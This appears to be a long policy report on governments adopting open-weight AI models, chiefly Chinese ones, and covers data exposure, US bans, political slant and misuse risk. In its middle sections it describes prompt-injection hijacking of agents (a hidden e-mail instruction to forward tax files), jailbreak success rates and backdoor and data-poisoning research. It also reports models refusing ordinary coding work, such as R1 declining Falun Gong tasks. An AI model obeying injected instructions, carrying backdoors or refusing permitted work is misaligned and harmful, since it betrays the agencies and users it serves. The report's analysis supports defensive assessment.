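If a tax clerk pastes a citizen's letter into DeepSeek's app, the letter goes to a server in China. In its order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warns that creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track the user, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). DHS also warns that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services wide powers over private companies' systems, so they could read officials' prompts and work out what an agency is doing. Open Magazine's *Why the US Wants DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives the example of a draft procurement document that reveals a coming purchase. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over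 similar worries, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

An agency avoids these risks by running the weights on a network with no outside connection. The weights are only numbers and cannot send data anywhere, but the software around them can. Some older file formats for weights can run hidden commands when opened, and some models come with their own code. An agency can use a format that holds only numbers and a standard program that its staff have checked.

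| Risk | Developer's app or API | Weights on the agency's own offline servers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or its government reads the data | Yes | No |
| The developer changes or filters the answers | Yes | No |
| Training has slanted the answers | Yes | Yes, though the agency can retrain the model |
| A document hijacks the model | Yes | Yes, but stolen data has no way out |
| The model writes insecure code | Yes | Yes |
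| Somebody has hidden behaviour in the model | Yes | Yes, though the agency can search for it |

### Slanted answers

DeepSeek's own service censors answers through a filter in the app and through what the model learned in training. Wired found in January 2025 that the app would begin to answer a question on a sensitive subject and then delete the text. Running R1 elsewhere avoided that filter, but the model still avoided some subjects and repeated official positions on others.

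In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

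A second test shows how much the language of the question matters. In November 2025 CAISI put political questions to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. On average, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

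A ministry that checks a model only in English could therefore miss most of the problem. It should test the model in every language its staff and citizens will use, because answers in Kazakh or Swahili may not resemble those in Spanish. The slant matters little for a tax letter, but much more if a school uses the model to teach history or a foreign ministry uses it to summarise a dispute with China, because a reader can't easily notice what a summary leaves out.

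### Can further training remove the slant?

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1. Its experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese authorities censor, and the company trained R1 further on some 40,000 related prompts to produce a model called R1 1776. Perplexity found that the new model answered freely on a test of more than 1,000 sensitive questions, and that it did about as well as the original at reasoning and mathematics.

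In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Their program writes the start of the model's reply, which leads the model to list subjects it has learned to avoid. The model showed little sign of censorship, but a compressed copy again refused questions in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. An agency whose computers lack the memory for the uncompressed model would compress it in the same way, so the agency needs to test the exact copy it plans to run.

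Training a Chinese model for another purpose does not protect against its political slant. Sunflower, the Ugandan model built on Qwen 3, still gave some answers favourable to Beijing. A state that adapts a Chinese model to its own language should remove the slant separately, using training examples and a test designed for that purpose.

### Documents that give orders

A model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Suppose the finance ministry gives an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, access to its e-mail. An e-mail then arrives with an instruction hidden in white type to forward the ten most recent tax files to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the sender has hijacked it.

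In 2025, CAISI put agents in a simulated workplace and tried to divert them from their tasks with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away passwords. A ministry can't judge from the ratio alone how often this would happen, since 12 times could mean 12% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%.

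Newer Chinese models can resist hijacking much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre ran the weights of Zhipu's June 2026 model on its own servers, so the results apply to the model and not to Zhipu's service. The testers hid 31 publicly available attacks in e-mails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then repeatedly generated new attacks aimed at each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American ones. That second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

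The comparison also favours the closed models because CAISI tested them with their developers' filters, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards trained into its weights. This fairly reflects what each buyer gets on the first day, but an agency can add its own filters. It can also limit the damage by withholding tools. For example, an assistant that can only draft replies cannot forward a tax file, even if a letter it reads contains instructions to do so.

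The 2025 evaluation found a similar gap in jailbreaking, where the user, rather than a document, tricks the model into breaking its rules. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. For a government chatbot, the most likely result is embarrassment when somebody publishes a screenshot of abusive text under a ministry's logo. Criminals can get the same help by downloading the weights themselves, which is a separate problem.

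CAISI has a political stake in its findings. Under the AI Action Plan, it must look for malign influence in Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to announce that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also reported GLM-5.2's good results, which it would probably have played down if the exercise were purely political. A bigger limitation is the age of its results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested how well K3 can attack computer systems but did not cover censorship or hijacking, so a ministry choosing K3 would have to run those tests itself.

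### Political words and insecure code

The American security company CrowdStrike found a stranger effect in November 2025. It gave 50 programming tasks to the open-weight version of R1 and added details that should make no difference to the code, such as where the customer was based. It used 121 combinations of these details and ran each prompt five times. For comparison, it gave the same prompts to two open-weight models from Western companies and a smaller DeepSeek model.

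When the prompt contained no political detail, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. That rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for the banned religious movement Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. The Western models nearly always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused these results.

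CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to avoid certain subjects had accidentally made its work worse when those subjects came up, and the result is not evidence of sabotage. Chance may also have contributed, because each of the 121 combinations had only 250 answers and some will look bad by luck. The 8-point rise is probably too large to be luck alone, but the figure for Tibet may be too high.

An agency should worry more about the ordinary error rate, because nearly a fifth of the programs were unsafe even when the request had no political wording. The problem isn't confined to Chinese models. Veracode, a company that checks software for flaws, tested more than 100 language models in 2025 and found security flaws in 45% of the code they wrote. The two companies used different tasks and definitions, so their percentages aren't comparable. Either percentage is reason enough to have a person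 or a scanning program review generated code before it goes into a tax system, whoever made the model.

### Why inspection cannot rule out hidden behaviour

An agency that holds the weights can test a model as often as it likes, without the developer seeing the prompts. If the agency tests the model on 500 ordinary letters and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.6% of similar letters. At 100,000 letters a month, there could still be almost 600 failures each month.

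The calculation doesn't work for a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase or situation triggers it. Someone who plants a backdoor will pick a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> ten-token phrases, so nobody can test them all.

In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic built an example of such a backdoor by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training a model specifically to stop misbehaving on prompts that had set it off sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. A ministry's own fine-tuning would therefore be a poor way to remove a backdoor from a suspect model.

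People other than the developer can also plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text that included a few poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where anyone can publish 250 pages. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was far smaller than Kimi K3, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could make a frontier model steal passwords with so few documents.

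Holding the weights does make some backdoors detectable. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by a Microsoft team, describes a scanner that works even when the trigger is unknown. Models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner gets the model to leak fragments of its training text. It then tries these fragments as triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations. The team tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

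Microsoft's backdoor scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. Microsoft found it harder to reconstruct triggers for open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which is what a government might fear most. A positive result is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor. An attacker who has read the paper can also try to design a backdoor that the scanner misses.

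An agency could also search the training data, but few developers publish it, and finding 250 unknown documents among trillions of tokens is hard even with access. It is more practical to limit what a hidden fault could do. A fault can do little harm in a model that summarises letters on an isolated network, with a clerk reading each draft, but a great deal if the same model has permission to change payment records.

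### The same questions for American models

A foreign ministry that uses an American company's API faces a similar data risk. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can use a warrant to obtain data that American companies store abroad. American courts are more independent than Chinese ones, but they mainly protect people in the United States. Running an American open-weight model such as Muse Spark Open offline removes this risk, as it does with Qwen.

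American models have political leanings as well. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked Western and Chinese models to describe political figures, then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. The results varied with the language of the question and the developer's location. CAISI's tests could not show an American slant because they counted only Chinese Communist Party narratives. A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia would learn more by testing models with its own questions about sanctions, wars and disputes that involve the United States.

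In CAISI's tests, American models resisted hijacking and jailbreaking better than Chinese models did, and no comparable study shows an American model refusing ordinary programming work because of a customer's religion. A model's nationality is a weaker guide to hidden behaviour. It affects who might have a motive to plant a backdoor, but nobody can prove that an American model lacks one either. Closed American models are even harder to check because the customer cannot scan the weights.

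### The American bans

The DHS order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, did not publish it until 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove any they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency with a compelling reason can ask for an exception within 60 days, and the government's cyber-security agency, CISA, decides. If the 60 days ran from the date on the order, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. The order does not cover national security systems and, as The Korea Times notes, does not bind private businesses or individuals.

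The legal basis for the DeepSeek ban is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude a risky supplier from federal purchasing after a council of agencies recommends it. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) quotes the order's reference to "multiple threat vectors". Most involve the hosted service: Chinese servers, account data, prompts and flaws in the iPhone app. In the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, the only claim about the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The interim precautions, such as monitoring network traffic, would help catch data leaving an agency but not reveal a slanted answer or a flawed program.

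The order nevertheless seems to cover local copies. Open Magazine reports that the order's definition extends to model weights. The passages in Bot Mutiny do not mention weights, but "products" and "implementations" are broad enough to include them. Perplexity's R1 1776 would then probably be forbidden, even on an American server with no connection to China. It is less clear whether the order covers a Qwen model trained on R1's answers. Because the ban is based on the company rather than the risk, it does not cover Qwen itself, Kimi or GLM, although Kimi K2 Thinking was as censored in Chinese as R1-0528.

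Such a blunt rule is defensible because it is easy to enforce, and many agencies lack the staff to test a model or to notice that an "offline" server has a connection. American agencies also give up little, because they can use strong American models instead. A poorer government that copied the ban might lose a cheap model it could have run safely.

The Pentagon's restrictions are just as broad. Farrell notes that the US Navy told its members in 2025 not to use DeepSeek. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence act whose section 1532 requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Because the act defines the banned AI by its developer, the ban also covers a copy running on an isolated Pentagon server.

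A rule from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, treats "fully open" models differently from open-weight ones. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, an early draft would have banned foreign AI from GSA contracts, including open-source components. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that a main contractor does not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to a fully open model, but that open-weight models get no such exception. Under the definition in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, a fully open model's design, weights, code and training data must all be public. Switzerland's Apertus would probably qualify, while Qwen would not.

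The distinction makes some sense because public data gives inspectors more to examine, but it ignores where the model runs. Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, had urged GSA to make obligations "follow the data, not the model’s authorship". Nvidia benefits when agencies run more models, but his test would distinguish using a model through a Chinese API from running it on an isolated server, which none of these rules does clearly.

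The US government has also used its supply-chain powers against an American developer. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court later read the 2018 act broadly and upheld the Pentagon's removal of the company. The dispute was about the uses Anthropic would permit, not a flaw in its models. Another government deciding whether to trust a model should therefore look at the tests behind an American ban rather than treat the ban itself as a finding that the model is unsafe.

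## Does publishing weights make dangerous misuse harder to prevent?

Publishing weights makes misuse harder to prevent, because the developer can no longer watch how people use the model, ban a criminal or take the model back. The extra danger is small if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. The extra danger from hacking grew in 2026, when open-weight models narrowed the gap to within months of closed models that American companies were withholding from the public. But withholding a model isn't always safer, since it can delay a hospital's security staff longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service.

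### What a developer gives up

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the model without the filter Anthropic added after Amazon's report in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that releases weights also permanently loses the ability to detect misuse on private systems, ban users or withdraw the model.

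A published model can have safeguards, mainly training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models without these safeguards. A commercial host can monitor its customers, but a criminal with suitable chips can run the model without a host.

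For the largest models, those chips are a real obstacle. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. But Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 and among the best open-weight models at hacking, has only 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to 4 bits each, the parameters take up 160 gigabytes. Three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the model and the text it is processing, and a criminal gang could rent that many.

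Closed models can be misused too. Users sometimes jailbreak them, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that researchers have weakened a closed model's safeguards through its developer's own fine-tuning service. A developer that notices such misuse can close the account or repair the service, but it cannot recall weights it has published, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model.

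### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters want to write convincing fake letters from a tax office. If 950 of them can already do it with a free chatbot, a new open-weight model that writes equally good letters helps at most 50 more.

Suppose 1,000 people want to break into a hospital's network and only 20 have the skill. Some closed models could help the rest, but their developers restrict access or block such requests. An open-weight model that lets another 200 succeed raises the number of capable attackers from 20 to 220, even if it is weaker than the closed models. Marginal risk therefore rises as open models approach the capability level at which developers restrict closed ones. It should be measured against what a criminal can get a closed model to do, not what that model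 can do for a vetted customer.

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning in 2025 before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained a test copy to carry out malicious tasks, and released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues call this comparison a moving target. If five releases in a row each add 10% to the danger, a developer could call each one a small step, even though the total danger rises by 61%. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point.

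### How close open models are on hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) without human help. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) had warned that an open-weight model could also build complete exploits.

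They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other tests support much of what they found. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed ones.

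GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% at building exploits, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

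*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, combines several cyber tests into one index. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, a longer lag than the four months Epoch AI found in May for general ability. If the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, it matched models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, which the public could already rent, although with safeguards. If the lag is counted from the October analysis, the comparison is with models from March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

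In July, the British institute had tested Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, and measured a gap of about four months on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened again between July and October.

These gaps give defenders time to prepare. In June the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to get ready for faster and larger attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this as a sign that governments no longer thought they could keep such abilities from attackers. The exploit scores suggest that restrictions still had some value in August, because the best withheld model was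 clearly better at building attacks than any downloadable model.

The models differ more in their safeguards than in their abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The British institute, which has no model to sell, also said safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

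### From a test to an attack

The most concrete example of what a published model can do involves the Firefox browser. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so attackers can read the fix and work out which flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, when given such fixes, built working exploits for six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to read a user's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the user to load a malicious web page.

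Simulations are weaker evidence of how attacks on a well-protected organisation would go, because the British institute's simulated networks have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A bank with a good security team would be harder to attack than these networks, but a small ministry that nobody monitors at night might not be.

Evidence from real attacks is scarce. In August the security firm Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this report alone doesn't show that published weights made the attack possible.

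Defenders can use the same abilities. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3 helped it document 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes, tests and installs a fix, and an attacker needs only one flaw that people have been slow to fix.

### Biological risk

There is much less public evidence on biology. The British institute warns that its cyber results do not measure other abilities. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks. In SaferAI's tests, the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Completing such tasks is still far from making a pathogen, which takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

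Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports, one by the US National Academies of Sciences and one by the research organisation RAND. Both organisations concluded that the AI systems of the time could not create a biological threat by themselves and that a user needed considerable expertise. RAND was more worried about how fast language models were improving. Models have advanced a great deal since, so these reports offer little reassurance about the models of late 2026. Governments can also act against misuse in ways that don't depend on the model, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

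### Who does withholding delay?

Withholding a model at most delays a determined state, which may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival to publish something similar. In a 2026 welfare model, Commey compares how withholding affects attackers and defenders.

The model covers four policies. A developer can keep an AI model closed, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any safeguards. Commey chose the values below for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

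| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>S</sub> | How fast sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute while the model is withheld | 0.95 a year, an average wait of 1.05 years |
| λ<sub>D</sub> | The same for ordinary defenders | 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years |
| q | How useful the model is to a group | 1.10 for attackers, 0.95 for defenders |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunists, who misuse a model only if it is easy to get | 0.62 without safeguards |
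| b | Yearly benefits such as privacy and competition | 0.08 if closed, 0.34 if open with safeguards |
| I | One-off expected loss because nobody can recall the weights | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |
| μ | How fast selected defenders turn early access into working protection | 2.5 a year, an average of about five months |
| ρ | Discount rate, which makes later gains and losses count for less | 0.35 a year |

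The central condition is that attackers find substitutes faster than defenders (λ<sub>S</sub> > λ<sub>D</sub>). If they do, withholding the model gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders get. The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. With the values in the table, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have one after a year. Publishing the model raises both figures to 100%, so it adds q × e<sup>−λt</sup> to what each group can do.

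Withholding weights helps if attackers find substitutes more slowly than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, the annual rates of finding substitutes are 0.2 for attackers (λ<sub>S</sub>) and 1.5 for defenders (λ<sub>D</sub>), and the model is equally useful to both (q = 1). After a year without publication, only 18% of attackers have a substitute, compared with 78% of defenders. Publication would then add 0.82 to the attackers' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. Waiting is better unless a unit of capability does nearly four times as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in attackers' hands. The example might fit a skill that no published model has but that defenders can buy in a commercial security product.

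Withholding a model does not make a hostile state less dangerous if that state already has a substitute, but it can still be the better choice. Publishing with safeguards is better if the yearly gain from stronger defence and other benefits, minus the yearly harm from opportunists, exceeds ρ times the extra one-off loss. With the table's values, and no comparable loss from keeping the model closed, that threshold is 0.35 × 0.38, or about 0.13. Suppose defenders prevent harm worth 0.30 a year and there are no other benefits. If opportunists do harm worth 0.10 a year, the net gain is 0.20 and the developer should publish. If they do harm worth 0.25, the net gain is 0.05 and the developer should withhold the model.

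Publishing a model's weights can give petty criminals capabilities they lack, so the argument that "the Chinese already have it" is incomplete. But petty criminals gained access to GLM-5.3's capabilities once Zhipu published it. Withholding another model with the same skills and no better safeguards would now protect hardly anyone, though withholding a stronger one still could.

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender has protection working before attackers find a substitute or the developer publishes the weights. Zhipu gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights. With the values in the table, a defender with a two-week head start has about a 9% chance of being protected in time. With four months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the chance is about half.

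Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, staying closed in 18% and publishing with hardly any safeguards in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. Staying closed came out best in 8% of combinations when Commey allowed the values to vary less and in 32% when they could vary more, so the result depends heavily on which values the analyst considers plausible.

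Nobody can yet measure six of the things a real decision would need:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain a substitute
- how long different defenders take, and what it costs them to do so legally
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into protection that works
- how many attackers would act only if a model were public, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defensive work wider access produces, and whether a model makes attack or protection cheaper
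- how often closed models refuse legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get permission

The published cyber gaps don't provide this missing information. They measure the time between the releases of two comparable models, but a spy agency might steal a model the week it is finished, and a rural hospital might never manage to run one. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help with a break-in, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

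### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting weights without offering a supervised alternative moves the danger instead of reducing it. People would use tools that their employers had banned, turn to suppliers outside Western rules or depend more on foreign cloud companies. The Global South would suffer most because it has the least computing power of its own.

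Gomes's evidence for hidden use is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that determined buyers evade export controls, and weights are much easier to smuggle than chips, but it does not show how many other buyers the controls stopped. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cyber-security leaders, 69% knew or suspected that staff were using public AI tools against company rules. But a company ban on a chatbot differs from a state restriction on weights, and the developer of a closed chatbot can still see what staff type.

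Publishing weights also makes use harder to monitor, because somebody who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no record with Zhipu or anyone else. Gomes accepts that published weights allow unsupervised use and proposes building checks into the chips that run models, but it would take years to cover the chips already in use. For now, publishing weights hides all the use that people choose to run themselves, though restricting them might also hide some use that a provider could have monitored. Gomes gives no figures to show which effect is larger.

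The argument about dependence has better support. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host a public cloud region, and that 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most countries can't train a large model, so published weights are their only way to have their own copy of one.

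Even so, a narrow restriction need not deepen that dependence much. If developers withheld only models with exceptional hacking skills, Uganda could still adapt Qwen to its languages and Poland could still run its assistant, because nobody can recall the weights they already have. The exception is cyber-defence, where a national security team without a strong open-weight model would have to ask a foreign company for access to its model, which might refuse to examine an attack.

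### Tying release to assessed risk

Özcan and colleagues propose deciding model by model how open a release should be. Safety institutes would set thresholds for specific dangers, such as help with cyber-attacks, and test models against them. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold, its developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank limit who can see patients' records. Alternatively, the developer could let people work with the model in a controlled environment without getting a copy. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

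This answers part of Gomes's objection by offering a supervised alternative. It also addresses the inconsistent rules by which developers currently judge their own models. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra precautions to its closed model Opus 4 because it might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published R1 with few restrictions, although Özcan and colleagues say it scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but nobody could tell without a common test.

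Leaks are a bigger weakness for restricted model downloads than for UK Biobank, because a stolen patient database harms the people in it, while one leaked copy of a model gives everyone the capability the restrictions were meant to contain. If each of 500 approved researchers had a 0.2% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Keeping the model on a controlled server is safer, but a state would lose most of the independence that makes published weights attractive.

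Two releases in 2026 came close to this approach. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. NIST reported that K3 scored 32% on a test of building exploits, ahead of GLM-5.2. Governments can therefore test a model before its weights are released if the developer first offers it as a service. Zhipu went further by having vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 during its two-week delay. It then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, and the safeguards proved easy to bypass in later tests. A delay improves safety only if someone uses it to fix problems or if a bad result can stop the release.

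The tests should also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available, which a simple capability threshold ignores. Refusing to publish a model no better than GLM-5.3 would deprive defenders of a tool without denying attackers anything new. But this rule rewards whichever developer publishes first, since every later one can cite that release to justify its own. A threshold would work much better if the leading American and Chinese developers all followed it.

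### Who bears the harm?

Zhipu decided to publish GLM-5.3 in consultation with partners it had chosen. Malawi's health ministry had no say, but criminals can use the model against its hospitals as easily as against anyone's. An exploit that cost $1,000 to build works on every computer with the same flaw. If criminals use it on 100 targets, it costs them $10 per target, so even a poor clinic becomes worth attacking.

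Countries with weak defences also gained little from the months in which closed models were ahead. That lead helps defenders who can use the closed models, and in July only selected American organisations had access to Mythos 5. Other countries benefit when someone fixes software they use, but only once they install the fix. A hospital whose two technicians update its machines every three months can remain exposed to a flaw for up to 90 days after the fix comes out. The Firefox test suggests that an attacker can exploit the flaw cheaply in that time.

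Commey's model adds everyone's gains and losses together, so this problem doesn't show up in the result. Suppose a release saves companies in rich countries $10 billion through better defence and costs hospitals and ministries in poor countries $1 billion. The total is a net gain of $9 billion, which favours release, even though the people who lose get no compensation and had no vote.

Keeping models closed is also unfair to these countries, because they would have to rely on American companies to decide who deserves protection. Their own engineers can work with a published model. In the British institute's tests, one long simulated attack on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, and a ministry could use the same model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Running the model would cost far less than paying people to repair those weaknesses.

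Commey suggests tying a head start to results, such as tested repairs and help for organisations that could not install them alone. Developers could also include national cyber-security teams from poorer countries among the first recipients. Each extra recipient makes a leak somewhat more likely, but a team that receives only the list of flaws and repairs cannot leak the model's weights.

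## How can states restrict the release and use of open weights?

A state can reliably keep a model from spreading only before someone publishes its weights. After that, it can make the model harder to find, rent or use, mainly for companies and public bodies that have something to lose by breaking the rules. It cannot take back a copy that a ministry in another country has already downloaded. As of late 2026, the United States has no general control on published weights. China has drafted controls that would let most open releases continue, and the European Union requires documentation and risk tests but not prior permission.

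### Five points of control

Before release, a government with authority over the developer can require testing or a licence, or forbid publication. A ban keeps the weights with the developer unless somebody leaks or steals them. But the government has no such power over a foreign developer, which may publish an equally capable model a few months later.

After a model is released, a state can next act through the download platform. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a model. That would stop casual users and break programs that fetch the model automatically, but it would not stop anyone who could get a copy elsewhere. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, and Alibaba's download site, ModelScope, is in China. Hugging Face would also have to find the model's derivatives, and Qwen alone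 has more than 150,000.

Commercial hosts are easier to control, at least for the largest models, because few organisations can run a model as large as K3 themselves. A host knows who its customers are and can cut them off. But a national rule doesn't bind hosts in other countries, and people using small models don't need a host. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

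Chips and cloud services are another such chokepoint. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced Chinese models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the compute to run them on a threatening scale. This argument is reasonable for K3 but not for Zhipu's own GLM-5.3, which fits on three rented chips when compressed. Chip controls also limit hospitals as much as criminals, and they have no effect on models that run on a phone.

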